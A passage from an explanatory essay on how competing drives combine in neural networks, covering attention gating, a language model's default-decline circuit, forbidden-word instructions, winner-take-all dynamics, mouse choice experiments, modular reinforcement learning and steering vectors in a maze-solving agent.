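| Change to the heads' outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.026 |
| Multiply by sigmoid gate | 5.761 |
| Multiply by sigmoid gate, one number per head | 5.792 |
| Multiply by Swish gate | 5.822 |
| Add a Swish term | 5.821 |
| Multiply by sigmoid gate that ignores the input | 5.917 |
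| Multiply by gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that multiplicative gates work better than additive ones. The table supports this less clearly than it first appears to, because the best multiplicative gate used a sigmoid and the additive one used Swish. When both used Swish, the results were practically equal. A gate helped most when it could depend on the input and come close to zero. The best gate's average value was only 0.116, so it removed most of a typical head's output.

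The gate also cut the share of attention going to the first token of the text from 46.7% to 4.8%. A head has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant, and models often use the first token for this. A gated head can reduce its output instead. At the fork, such a gate could let the corner cue shut off a head that carries the cheese signal, but the experiments didn't test competing behaviours.

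### A default that familiar names switch off

The clearest example of a cue for one behaviour suppressing the mechanism behind another comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward neurons, made up of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers traced how the features affected one another on particular prompts, then tested their findings by changing those features in the original model.

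When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a record of such a person. Features related to sport promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly. The user-assistant conversation format was enough to activate this group, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names made this group more active.

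When asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". Features for known entities and known answers were now active and had inhibitory connections to the "can't answer" features, which were all weaker than before or inactive.

When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make Haiku decline to answer.

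The same circuit can produce a false answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, probably because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the features for declining. Inhibiting those known-answer features strongly enough made Haiku decline. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku declined, and the known-answer features were inactive. Activating them made it invent an answer.

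Recognising a name evidently differs from knowing the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, independently found directions in language models that detect whether the model recognises an entity. In a related forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, but steering its recognition features still worked.

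The Haiku circuit resembles max(0, c − 2s), where c is the conversation format and s is a familiar name. If the familiar name reduces a "can't answer" feature to zero, it cross-gates the format, meaning the format contributes less through that feature than it would with an unfamiliar name. If the feature only becomes weaker, its inputs may just be adding.

The evidence for a gate is that some "can't answer" features became inactive. The model's answers alone wouldn't show a gate, because simply adding the effects of an unfamiliar name and a conversation could make the model decline only when both are present, as in the network that tests divisibility by 6. To measure the gate's size, we would need the log-odds of declining for familiar and unfamiliar names, both with and without the conversation format.

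The tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. They had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, which suggests that the circuit is incomplete. The method also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't show whether a familiar name suppresses declining by changing where heads attend.

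### When an instruction not to say a word fails

An instruction can also fail to suppress a strong tendency. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is", and told it not to use that answer. Rana defined the "semantic pressure" toward the forbidden word as the probability that the model would answer with it without the instruction. This probability included different capitalisations of the word but excluded longer words, such as "Parisian" for "Paris".

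Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the instruction. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when the pressure was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. Individual prompts varied widely around this trend.

Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model, always choosing the most likely token, used the forbidden word in its answer. Among high-pressure prompts, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average in successes but by only 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because a word that remains probable is likely to appear.

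For the first token of the forbidden word, the average probability in high-pressure prompts fell from 0.93 to 0.22 in successes and from 0.94 to 0.86 in failures. Converted to log-odds, these averages fell by roughly 3.9 and 0.9, so the gap isn't just an effect of softmax. The same instruction therefore had very different effects on prompts with similar pressure.

The instruction not to use a word raised that word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. This could happen without a gate if mentioning the word adds more to its logit than "do not" subtracts. A simple explanation based on attention fits the results less well, because the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes.

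Rana then split the word's logit into contributions from each layer. In the last layer, for high-pressure prompts with the instruction, these were:

| Outcome | Feed-forward contribution | Attention contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Failure | +12.4 | −0.8 |

Attention slightly lowered the word's logit in both groups. The feed-forward layer accounted for about 2.8 of the 3.2 logits separating the groups, and attention for the other 0.4. Without the instruction, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups.

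The instruction seems to change how strongly the feed-forward layer promotes the word, as a gate would. But the total of +9.7 could also combine neurons that still promote the word at full strength with others that suppress it. The layer could also be amplifying a signal that earlier components had already reduced. If it always added twice the signal it received, reducing that signal from 6 to 5 would lower its contribution from 12 to 10 without any gating. The figures also cover only the forbidden word's logit, so they don't show whether every word's logit changed by the same amount, which wouldn't affect the answer.

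Replacing activations narrows down where the suppression happens. Rana ran the prompts with the instruction but replaced the final token's residual stream, after one layer at a time, with the stream from a run without it. In successes, this raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 after layer 24 or 25, by 0.24 after layer 26, and by 0.38 after layer 27, the last. The last figure is the instruction's average effect on these prompts, because only the conversion to probabilities follows that layer. The small effects after layers 24 and 25 show that the last two layers could still apply most of the suppression, presumably by reading the instruction from earlier tokens.

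In the failures tested, the same replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so the instruction had on average made the word more likely. Replacing only one layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10 in either group.

An opposing term that is too small explains many of the failures at least as well as a gate that fails to close. In 40% of failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but the model still gave the word. The results come from one model giving one-word answers, and pressure varied between prompts that also differed in subject and wording. A better test would vary the pressure toward a single word, for instance by adding clues to the question, and measure its log-odds with and without the instruction. The instruction is an opposing term if it subtracts the same amount at every pressure, and a gate if it removes a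 constant share of the push toward the word.

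## When does competition leave a single winner?

Most of the gates described so far act in one direction, as when the corner cue weakens the cheese drive. If two drives inhibit each other, a small difference between them can grow until only one is still active, which is called winner-take-all competition. Always choosing the highest-scoring action is different, because it leaves the losing drive's contribution to the logits intact.

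### Two drives that inhibit each other

Let x₁ be the activity of the cheese drive and x₂ the activity of the corner drive. Each receives an input from its own cue, I₁ or I₂, and inhibits the other with strength w:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, I₁ − w·x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, I₂ − w·x₁)

Here dx₁/dt is the rate at which x₁ changes. The first term makes activity fade, and the second adds to it whenever the input exceeds the inhibition. The drives settle when both rates reach zero.

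Suppose the cheese input is 1.0 and the corner input is 0.9. If w is 0.5, the settled activities satisfy x₁ = 1.0 − 0.5x₂ and x₂ = 0.9 − 0.5x₁, so x₁ is about 0.73 and x₂ is about 0.53. Both drives are weaker than they would be alone, but both remain active.

Stronger inhibition changes this. As long as each drive's input exceeds its inhibition, the cheese drive's lead, d = x₁ − x₂, changes at the rate

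dd/dt = (w − 1)d + (I₁ − I₂)

With w = 0.5, the cheese drive's lead d changes at a rate of −0.5d + 0.1, so it settles at 0.2. With w = 2, the rate is d + 0.1, so the lead grows faster as it gets larger. If both drives start at zero, the cheese drive pulls ahead and silences the corner drive. If the corner drive starts more than 0.1 ahead, the rate is negative and the corner drive wins despite its weaker input.

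To compare this with the earlier examples, suppose the log-odds of turning toward the cheese equal x₁ − x₂. When only one cue is present, its drive settles at the value of its input, so the log-odds are 1.0 for the cheese cue and −0.9 for the corner cue.

| Inhibition w | Starting activities (cheese, corner) | Settled activities with both cues | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0 |
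| 0.5 | Any | 0.73 and 0.53 | +0.1 |
| 1 | Any | 1.0 and 0 | +0.9 |
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 1.0 and 0 | +0.9 |
| 2 | 0 and 0.3 | 0 and 0.9 | −1.0 |

The last two rows have the same inputs but opposite winners, so the outcome depends on history. For these inputs, this happens only when w is above about 1.11. When w is between 0.9 and about 1.11, the cheese drive wins from any starting point.

History also affects when the winner changes. Suppose w is 2 and the corner drive has won, with an activity of 0.9. The cheese drive stays silent until its input exceeds 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Once the cheese drive wins, its input can fall to 0.45 before the corner drive becomes active again. For any cheese input between 0.45 and 1.8, we can't predict the turn without knowing which drive won last.

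### A selector in the vertebrate brain

Animals have a similar problem, because different brain systems can drive incompatible movements of the same muscles. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, evolved to resolve these conflicts. They argued that a good selector should settle close contests quickly and keep the losing systems from distorting the chosen action. Winner-take-all circuits do both. A good selector should also avoid "dithering", or switching back and forth between closely matched options. Positive feedback to the current winner can prevent this.

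If every pair of systems inhibited each other, ten systems would need 10 × 9 = 90 connections. They would need only 20 if each had one connection to a central selector and one back. In the proposal, the basal ganglia are this selector. Their output constantly inhibits the brain's movement centres, and they select an action by lifting the inhibition for one system while maintaining or increasing it for the others.

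When researchers used drugs to block this inhibition of one movement centre in rats, the animals seemed unable to resist turning toward anything that touched their whiskers, and biting it if they could. This shows that the inhibition holds actions back, but it doesn't establish that the competition inside the basal ganglia is winner-take-all. Redgrave and colleagues also noted that the anatomical basis of the local inhibitory connections was still unknown.

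### Mice that are both hungry and thirsty

In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) directly tested a conflict between two drives. They restricted the food and water of 15 mice, held each mouse's head still, and placed two spouts, one for water and one for salted liquid food, at equal distances from its mouth. When a particular odour appeared, the mouse's first lick determined which reward it received. Each session continued for hundreds of trials, until the mouse was satisfied.

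The mice chose the same reward many times in a row and then abruptly switched, rather than satisfying one need completely before turning to the other or alternating regularly to keep the two needs equal. When hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, the mice repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time. The log-odds of choosing food were therefore above +2.2 after a food choice and below −2.2 after a water choice, a difference of more than 4.4. The previous choice predicted the next one better than the two needs did.

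This persistence can't come from moving closer to one reward, since the mice couldn't move their heads. It also isn't just an effect of the last reward, because the researchers could predict a choice from activity recorded at once in many brain regions during the second before the odour appeared, whether or not the previous trial had brought a reward. This activity became less predictive just before a switch, which suggests that an internal state was already drifting.

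Their model represents that state as a point moving over a landscape with one well for food and another for water. Hunger and thirst set the depths of the wells:

change in state = pull down the local slope + random noise

The researchers fitted three numbers to the choices: the strength of the pull, the strength of the noise, and the weight of hunger and thirst relative to other needs. The point usually stays in one well, but noise sometimes carries it into the other. The model therefore predicts that a mouse is more likely to switch after a longer wait, even if its needs haven't changed, and the mice behaved this way. It also predicts that a brief increase in thirst will cause a switch only some of the time. When the researchers used light to activate thirst neurons for ten seconds in hungry mice, only some of the mice's choices switched to water.

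The two-drive equations with w = 2 also have two stable states, but without noise the agent would never switch while its inputs stayed constant. If eating reduced the food input, the agent would switch when that input fell to half the water input. Random switching under balanced needs therefore requires more than mutual inhibition. The landscape model doesn't specify which circuit creates the wells. Richman and colleagues found no single region that controlled the switches, but they recorded only a small fraction of the brain, so their results neither confirm nor rule out the basal ganglia as the selector.

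### Competition within one forward pass

A transformer computes each set of logits in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can't keep iterating until the activities settle. But later layers can inhibit what earlier ones wrote, so together they could carry out a limited number of steps of mutual inhibition. Suppose each layer changes the two activities by half the rate in the equations, starting from zero with w = 2. With inputs of 1.0 and 0.9, six layers bring the activities to 0.71 and 0.04, which is nearly a single winner. With inputs of 1.00 and 0.99, six layers bring them only to 0.37 and 0.29, and it takes eleven to reach 0.66 and 0.06. A network of fixed depth can therefore fail to produce a single winner when the inputs are close.

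Patrawala and colleagues measured cancellation between neighbouring layers, which shows that layers counteract what earlier layers wrote, but not that two drives inhibit each other. However the layers interact, a forward pass starts from the input alone, so which drive wins in that pass can't depend on anything missing from the input.

Designers can build competition into a layer. In *Transformers with Competitive Ensembles of Independent Mechanisms*, Lamb, He and colleagues (2021) divided layers into "mechanisms" with separate parameters. Each mechanism computes a score at each position in the input, and a softmax over these scores determines how much of its attention output each mechanism adds to its own part of the representation.

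In one test, the left half of each image was a handwritten digit and the right half was an unrelated picture. One mechanism became active only on the digit's side and the other only on the picture's. So a network can learn to use competition that is built into its design. Like attention's softmax, this competition takes a single step and never reduces a mechanism's share exactly to zero.

### When a model reads its own output

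A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes input to the next pass. An early choice can therefore become entrenched even if the drives only add within each pass. Suppose an agent at the fork repeatedly writes down which exit it intends to take, and the log-odds of writing "cheese" equal the number of times it has written "cheese" minus the number of times it has written "corner". The two are equally likely at first. If the agent writes "cheese", the chance of "cheese" is 73% next time, 88% after two in a row and 95% after three. After the first "cheese", there is about a 70% chance that the count for "corner" never catches up.

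This agent has no gates, and its log-odds are a plain sum over the words in its input. But someone who looked only at the maze would see the agent make opposite, persistent choices at the same fork in different runs. An agent without a written record could show something similar by moving, since a step toward the cheese may strengthen the cheese cue.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a related point about when a language model makes a choice. If a model is asked to think of a number in a game, every run with the same text so far has the same internal state, so no run can contain its own hidden choice of 7 until a sampled token makes it different from the others. If the model later says it had chosen 7, that isn't evidence of an earlier choice.

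A model can strongly favour one option before it writes anything. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gave models open-ended prompts such as "Think of a food". A model trained to follow instructions concentrated its probability on far fewer topics than its base model, which had only learned to predict text. When the researchers started the instruction-trained model's answer with text on a different topic, its next-token predictions became more uncertain, even if it had generated that text itself on another occasion. The early text therefore didn't simply replace the model's original preference, as it would in a complete winner-take-all process. In the base model, such text made the predictions less uncertain.

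In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how much a model's own answer affects its next one. Each conversation asked two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong fixed the first answer as either "Yes" or "No" and compared the log-odds of "Yes" to the second question. The two versions of each conversation differed only in that one-token answer, so it accounted for the whole difference in log-odds. The experiment covered 3,600 ordered pairs of questions and 22 models.

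The effect depended mostly on one direction in each model's residual stream, and that direction was shared across topics. When Armstrong fixed the stream's component along that direction at its average value in a range of layers, at most 17% of the effect remained in any model. Removing a random direction left at least 75% of the effect in the instruction-tuned models.

This is strong evidence that an earlier answer affects a later one, but the effect doesn't always reinforce the first answer. Armstrong also pushed the stream a fixed distance in the "Yes" direction. In three base models, this made "Yes" less likely for 0% to 21% of the second questions. In the instruction-tuned versions of those models, the share was 14% to 49%, and in one later release, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, it was 96%. Changing only that model's system prompt reversed the sign of the circuit that reads the direction.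 A reversed effect can be consistent, since calling chess a sport is a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But if an agent's record of its last turn made it less likely to repeat that turn, the loop would cause dithering instead of commitment.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how decisions formed in gpt-oss-20b, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The model moved through a small grid containing a key, a locked door and a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points, forced it to choose one of four moves, and read the logits.

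On average, the move the model eventually made had a probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. The chance of a change from one measured point to the next fell from 13% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 2% in the last tenth. This drop is better evidence of growing commitment than the settling point is, because any sequence of changes has a last one.

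The loop probably contributes to the model's rising preference, because when the researchers transplanted reasoning from another decision, the model's forced choice followed the transplanted text. But the model may also have become surer because it had worked out more of the problem. Its preference rose almost as much before it first named a move, so repeating a named move doesn't explain the rise. To separate entrenchment from ordinary progress, an experimenter could insert an arbitrary early statement of intent into otherwise identical reasoning and see whether the statement's effect on the log-odds grows or fades.

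### Letting one module act

In modular reinforcement learning, the designer chooses how the drives combine, whereas in a trained network researchers have to discover it. The agent contains several modules, each of which learns Q-values for its own reward. Q(x, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state x, with later rewards counting for less.

Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, introduced a rule that lets one module act at a time. Module i proposes its best action aᵢ with a weight Wᵢ, and the agent takes the action with the largest weight. Every losing module then adjusts its weight toward what it lost:

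Wᵢ(x) → Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − [rᵢ + γ max_b Qᵢ(y, b)]

Here rᵢ is the reward module i received, y is the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The winner's weight stays fixed. Over time, the module with the most to lose in a state tends to take control there.

Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two modules:

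| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Module 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1.1 | 1.9 |

If the module with the highest Q-value acts, the agent takes action 1. Under W-learning, module 2 wins and the agent takes action 2, because module 2 would lose 0.9 from action 1, while module 1 would lose only 0.1 from action 2. Adding the two modules' Q-values also leads to action 2.

Adding and W-learning can select different actions when the best compromise isn't the highest-valued action for any module. If we treat the logits from the earlier example, (3, 2, −2) and (−2, 2, 3), as two modules' Q-values, adding selects the second action, while W-learning can select only the first or the third.

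Humphrys compared several methods on a simulated house robot that had to clean up dirt, put out fires, recharge and follow strangers. A single learner scored 6.3 points per 100 steps, and a handwritten program with strict priorities scored 8.6. The two versions of W-learning that learned their weights scored 13.4 and 14.9. Letting the module with the highest Q-value act scored 15.3, and a version of W-learning that compared the modules' losses directly at every step scored 18.2. Selecting one module at a time can clearly work well, but Humphrys did not test adding the modules' values, and only predicted that it could make the robot dither between goals without finishing any.

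### When adding finds the best compromise

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents that add up their modules' Q-values for each action and take the action with the largest sum. They found that this leads to the best overall behaviour if each module learns with the Sarsa algorithm, but not if each uses the better-known Q-learning.

Sarsa estimates the future from the actions the agent actually takes. If the agent's reward is the sum of the modules' rewards, then under any fixed way of behaving, its expected total reward is the sum of the modules' expected totals. Adding accurate Sarsa values therefore gives the true value of each action for the whole agent. Q-learning instead assumes that the best action for that module will follow. Each module's estimate then describes a future in which it has control, and these futures can be incompatible.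 The sum is too high because

Σⱼ max_a Qⱼ(x, a) ≥ max_a Σⱼ Qⱼ(x, a)

The left side lets every module have its favourite action, while the right side makes them share one.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can paralyse an agent. Suppose the agent at the fork can take the cheese, take the corner or wait. Either goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The cheese and corner modules each value waiting at 0.9, because each calculates its value as if the agent will take that module's goal next. Waiting therefore scores 1.8 in total, while each goal scores 1, so the agent waits forever and receives no reward.

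Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between food and water because it can't choose. But the agent would still wait if the rewards were unequal. If the corner's reward were only 0.8, the estimated value of waiting would be 0.9 + 0.72 = 1.62, still the highest of any option. Adding randomness to the agent's choices wouldn't correct the estimates. If the modules' estimates were instead based on the agent taking the cheese after waiting, waiting would be worth 0.9 in total, and the agent would take the cheese at once.

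The researchers tested the alternatives in a maze game with fruit to collect and ghosts to avoid. When each module calculated values as if it would control all future actions, the agent got stuck at a high discount factor (γ). At a low γ it scored well but became unstable with added noise. With modules that treated future actions as random, the agent avoided fruit near ghosts, because random moves there could run it into one. With modules that predicted the agent's actual choices, it scored well and coped with noise.

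Adding also requires the modules to measure reward on comparable scales. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) simulated a rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the agent that added the modules' Sarsa values reached a lower overall score. An agent that learned which module to put in charge in each state did no worse than before. In a network trained as a whole, the same updates set the size of every drive's contribution, so training would tend to correct a mismatch that reduced the network's reward.

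The learned selector needs the designer to supply a separate reward for the agent's overall success. Like W-learning, it can't choose a compromise action that no module ranks first.

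## What do agents trained in mazes show?

The fork between cheese and corner is a simplified example of how a real network behaves, and nobody designed how that network's drives combine. Langosco and colleagues trained the network, and *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* analyses what it learned. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image in small overlapping patches. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze, and because it has no memory, its move depends only on that picture.

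During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. Reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and the trained agent nearly always reached the cheese. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Sometimes it went to the cheese, sometimes it ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner, and in some mazes it settled somewhere else.

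These mazes have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. In many of them, the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out together, then split at what the researchers call the decision square.

### An additive model of the agent's choices

The researchers ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and had cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. To predict which ones, the researchers used logistic regression on three distances:

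log-odds of reaching the cheese = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃

Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the maze's top-right square, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. All three coefficients were negative, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when it was farther away by any of these measures. The model's predictions were correct in 82.4% of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese.

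This model is additive in log-odds, so each extra step of distance to the cheese lowers the log-odds by the same amount wherever the corner is. But the researchers didn't fit a model with interaction terms, so we don't know whether one would have predicted better. Accuracy is also a coarse measure here, because it counts only whether the outcome the model rated likelier happened. The remaining errors could come from interactions, curved effects or missing variables, or from the agent sampling its moves from a probability distribution.

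The regression also predicts whether the agent eventually reached the cheese, not which way it turned at the decision square. Suppose an agent takes each correct step with a probability of 95% and never recovers from a mistake. It would complete a 5-step route 77% of the time and a 20-step route 36% of the time, even if its cheese drive were just as strong on the longer route. But such mistakes don't seem to be the whole explanation. When the researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the agent became much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square.

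It is more surprising that the straight-line distance d₃ matters. If the agent had learned only to collect its reward quickly, its choices would depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not on the distance through walls. The researchers take this as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the drive. The evidence is weaker than for the other two distances, because d₂ and d₃ are correlated at 0.89, and in a second batch of mazes the model did just as well without d₃.

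The most useful predictor was d₁, the distance between the cheese and the corner. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The corner's position seems to matter more for how much the cheese influences the choice than as an independent pull. If the corner pulled harder from nearby, the distance from the decision square to the corner should help to predict the choice, but on its own that distance did no better than always guessing "cheese".

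That could still be own-gating. The network found cheese only near the top right during training, so it may respond less to cheese elsewhere in the picture. The researchers' one rough measure of the cheese's position in the picture didn't beat the baseline either, but it gives the same value to cheese at the top left and cheese at the bottom right, so the result doesn't rule out own-gating. Maze size may also contribute, because only a large maze can have cheese far from its corner. A better test would let each distance have a curved effect, include the product of d₁ and d₂, and compare the predicted probabilities on new mazes.

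### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, one layer produces 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the picture. The researchers looked through the channels and found eleven with positive values near the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the positive values moved too.

To test whether the agent used this information, the researchers replaced the eleven channels' values with values from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry something else, since the action sometimes changed even when the location did not.

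The effect was much smaller when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Action probabilities changed by 1.26% with values from a random maze and by 0.88% with values from a maze whose cheese was in the same place. For eleven randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. The researchers had expected a clearer difference. One possible reason is that most squares in a maze offer no real choice, so changing the target matters at only a few.

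Changing a single number could also redirect the agent. The researchers set one value in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times its usual level near cheese, and the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze. They scored this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct route to a target. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. An agent with a score of 0.647 has only a 1.3% chance of following a ten-step route without a wrong move.

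Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits also worked less well far from the route to the top-right corner, and a larger edit to one channel didn't match the effect of editing more channels. The agent's tendency to head for the corner therefore seems to survive the edit, and its response to one channel seems to level off. Both could happen whether the drives add or gate one another.

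### Adding and subtracting vectors

The researchers also made steering vectors, which they could add to the activations in the same layer. They called the first the cheese vector:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They computed it with the agent at its starting square, where subtracting it gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. At every other square the subtraction is inexact, so it wasn't obvious that the method would work throughout the maze.

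Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector reduced the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, or from about +1.4 to −3.5 in log-odds. Adding the vector had almost no effect.

Turner made a second vector, the top-right vector, by editing the maze so that the agent could reach a square closer to the extreme top right and taking the activations in the edited maze minus those in the original. Adding this vector drew the agent toward the corner in many mazes, including some where the agent had previously stopped short. Subtracting it had almost no effect.

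The effect wasn't proportional to the size of the vector. In one maze, the vector had a minor effect at half size and a strong one at full size, but scaling it to five times its size added little. At twenty times, the agent's moves no longer made sense.

Turner then subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and Turner described the vectors' effects as "roughly additive". This surprised the researchers, who had thought the vectors might interfere with each other. Layers after the edit apply thresholds to their inputs, so two vectors that add in one layer don't necessarily have additive effects on the logits.

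The evidence for additivity consists of pictures with an arrow at each square of a maze, pointing in the direction the agent tends to move. An interaction could easily go unnoticed in such a picture. Suppose the log-odds of turning toward the cheese are +1.4 with no edit, −3.5 without the cheese vector, and −1 with the top-right vector. If the effects add, both edits together give −5.9, or a 0.3% chance of turning toward the cheese. If the top-right vector has no further effect once the cheese signal is gone, the log-odds stay at −3.5, or a 3% chance, and the arrow would look the same as it does at 0.3%.

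The vectors may also act in different places. In one of Turner's mazes, the top-right vector changed the agent's moves mostly in the upper right quarter, while the cheese was on the left. Two edits that affect different squares can both succeed without showing how the drives combine at any one square. Both edits also favour the corner over the cheese, so combining them doesn't test a strengthened cheese drive against a strengthened corner drive.

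### Why do the reverse operations do little?

Softmax might explain part of the asymmetry, but not all of it. If adding the cheese vector raised the log-odds by as much as subtracting it lowered them, the median chance of turning toward the cheese would rise from 81% to 99.8%, which the researchers would have noticed.

Saturation inside the network is more plausible. Suppose each cue produces a signal that must stay between 0 and 1. The cheese signal is already 1 when cheese is in view, and the path signal is 0 when there is no path to the extreme corner.

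| Vector | Signal before the edit | After adding | After subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1 | 2, cut to 1 | 0 |
| Top-right | 0 | 1 | −1, cut to 0 |

The table reproduces all four results without either drive influencing the other. It would also explain why five times the top-right vector had little more effect than the vector itself. In a sister network trained with cheese in the top-right six-by-six block, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze. This is consistent with saturation if that network's cheese signal was below its ceiling, but nobody has measured the ceiling in either network.

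The vectors may also change what the network detects rather than how strongly it pursues what it detects. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. A vector that reduced a general drive toward cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was. In two example mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent behave just as it did when the researchers removed the cheese, though in a third maze the behaviour differed. On this account, adding the vector gives the network no new information, since it already detects cheese at that spot. The edit to channel 55 also fits this account, because it put a cheese signal where there hadn't been one.

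A reader of Turner's results extended the idea to the top-right vector. Adding the vector may create the appearance of a path to the corner, while subtracting it removes a path that the network hadn't detected anyway. This is compatible with saturation, since a detector that is already fully on can't respond more strongly.

A gate could produce the same asymmetry if the corner cue limited how much the cheese drive could contribute. Adding the cheese vector would then do nothing at the decision square but should work in a maze with a weak corner cue. The researchers didn't report testing this. A gate also wouldn't by itself explain why subtracting the top-right vector fails, so saturated detection seems the simpler explanation.

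If the vectors do act on detection, a researcher could measure the interaction without them by drawing four versions of the same maze, with or without cheese and with or without a path to the extreme corner. The network would process only ordinary pictures.

### Preferences between pairs of objects

Results from one network may reflect an accident of its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent had to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and many then trained on a different object. Brown and Young tested every agent for 100 episodes on each of the 276 pairs of 24 objects.

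They asked whether an agent's choices fit a single score for each object, with

log-odds of reaching A before B = score(A) − score(B)

Each object's score must stay the same whichever object it is paired with. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agents would prefer in the rest. Excluding near ties, the predictions were right 89.7% of the time. Training didn't require this consistency, since no training maze offered a choice between two rewarded objects.

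The result favours an additive model, but it doesn't exclude gating. Suppose a cross, a ring and a plus have pulls of 3, 2 and 1, and the cross halves the pull of whatever appears with it. The log-odds are 3 − 1 = 2 for cross against ring and 2 − 1 = 1 for ring against plus. Fixed scores fitted to those two pairs would predict 3 for cross against plus, but the true value is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The scores would still correctly predict the preferred object in every pair. If every object halved every other object's pull, the scores would fit exactly, because all the differences would shrink by half.

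The predicted frequencies are more informative than the predicted winners. They were off by about 9 percentage points on average. Some of this error is chance, since a frequency estimated from 100 episodes has a standard error of 5 points when the true value is 50%. The rest could reflect a modest interaction between the drives.

Brown and Young also tested whether an object's colour and shape contribute separately to its score. The error between predicted and observed outcomes was 0.368 for guessing, 0.125 for an additive model that gave each colour and shape its own value, and 0.092 for a model that gave every object its own value. The additive model therefore achieved 88% of the per-object model's improvement over guessing. The other 12% may include interactions between colour and shape, but the per-object model also had more than twice as many values to fit.

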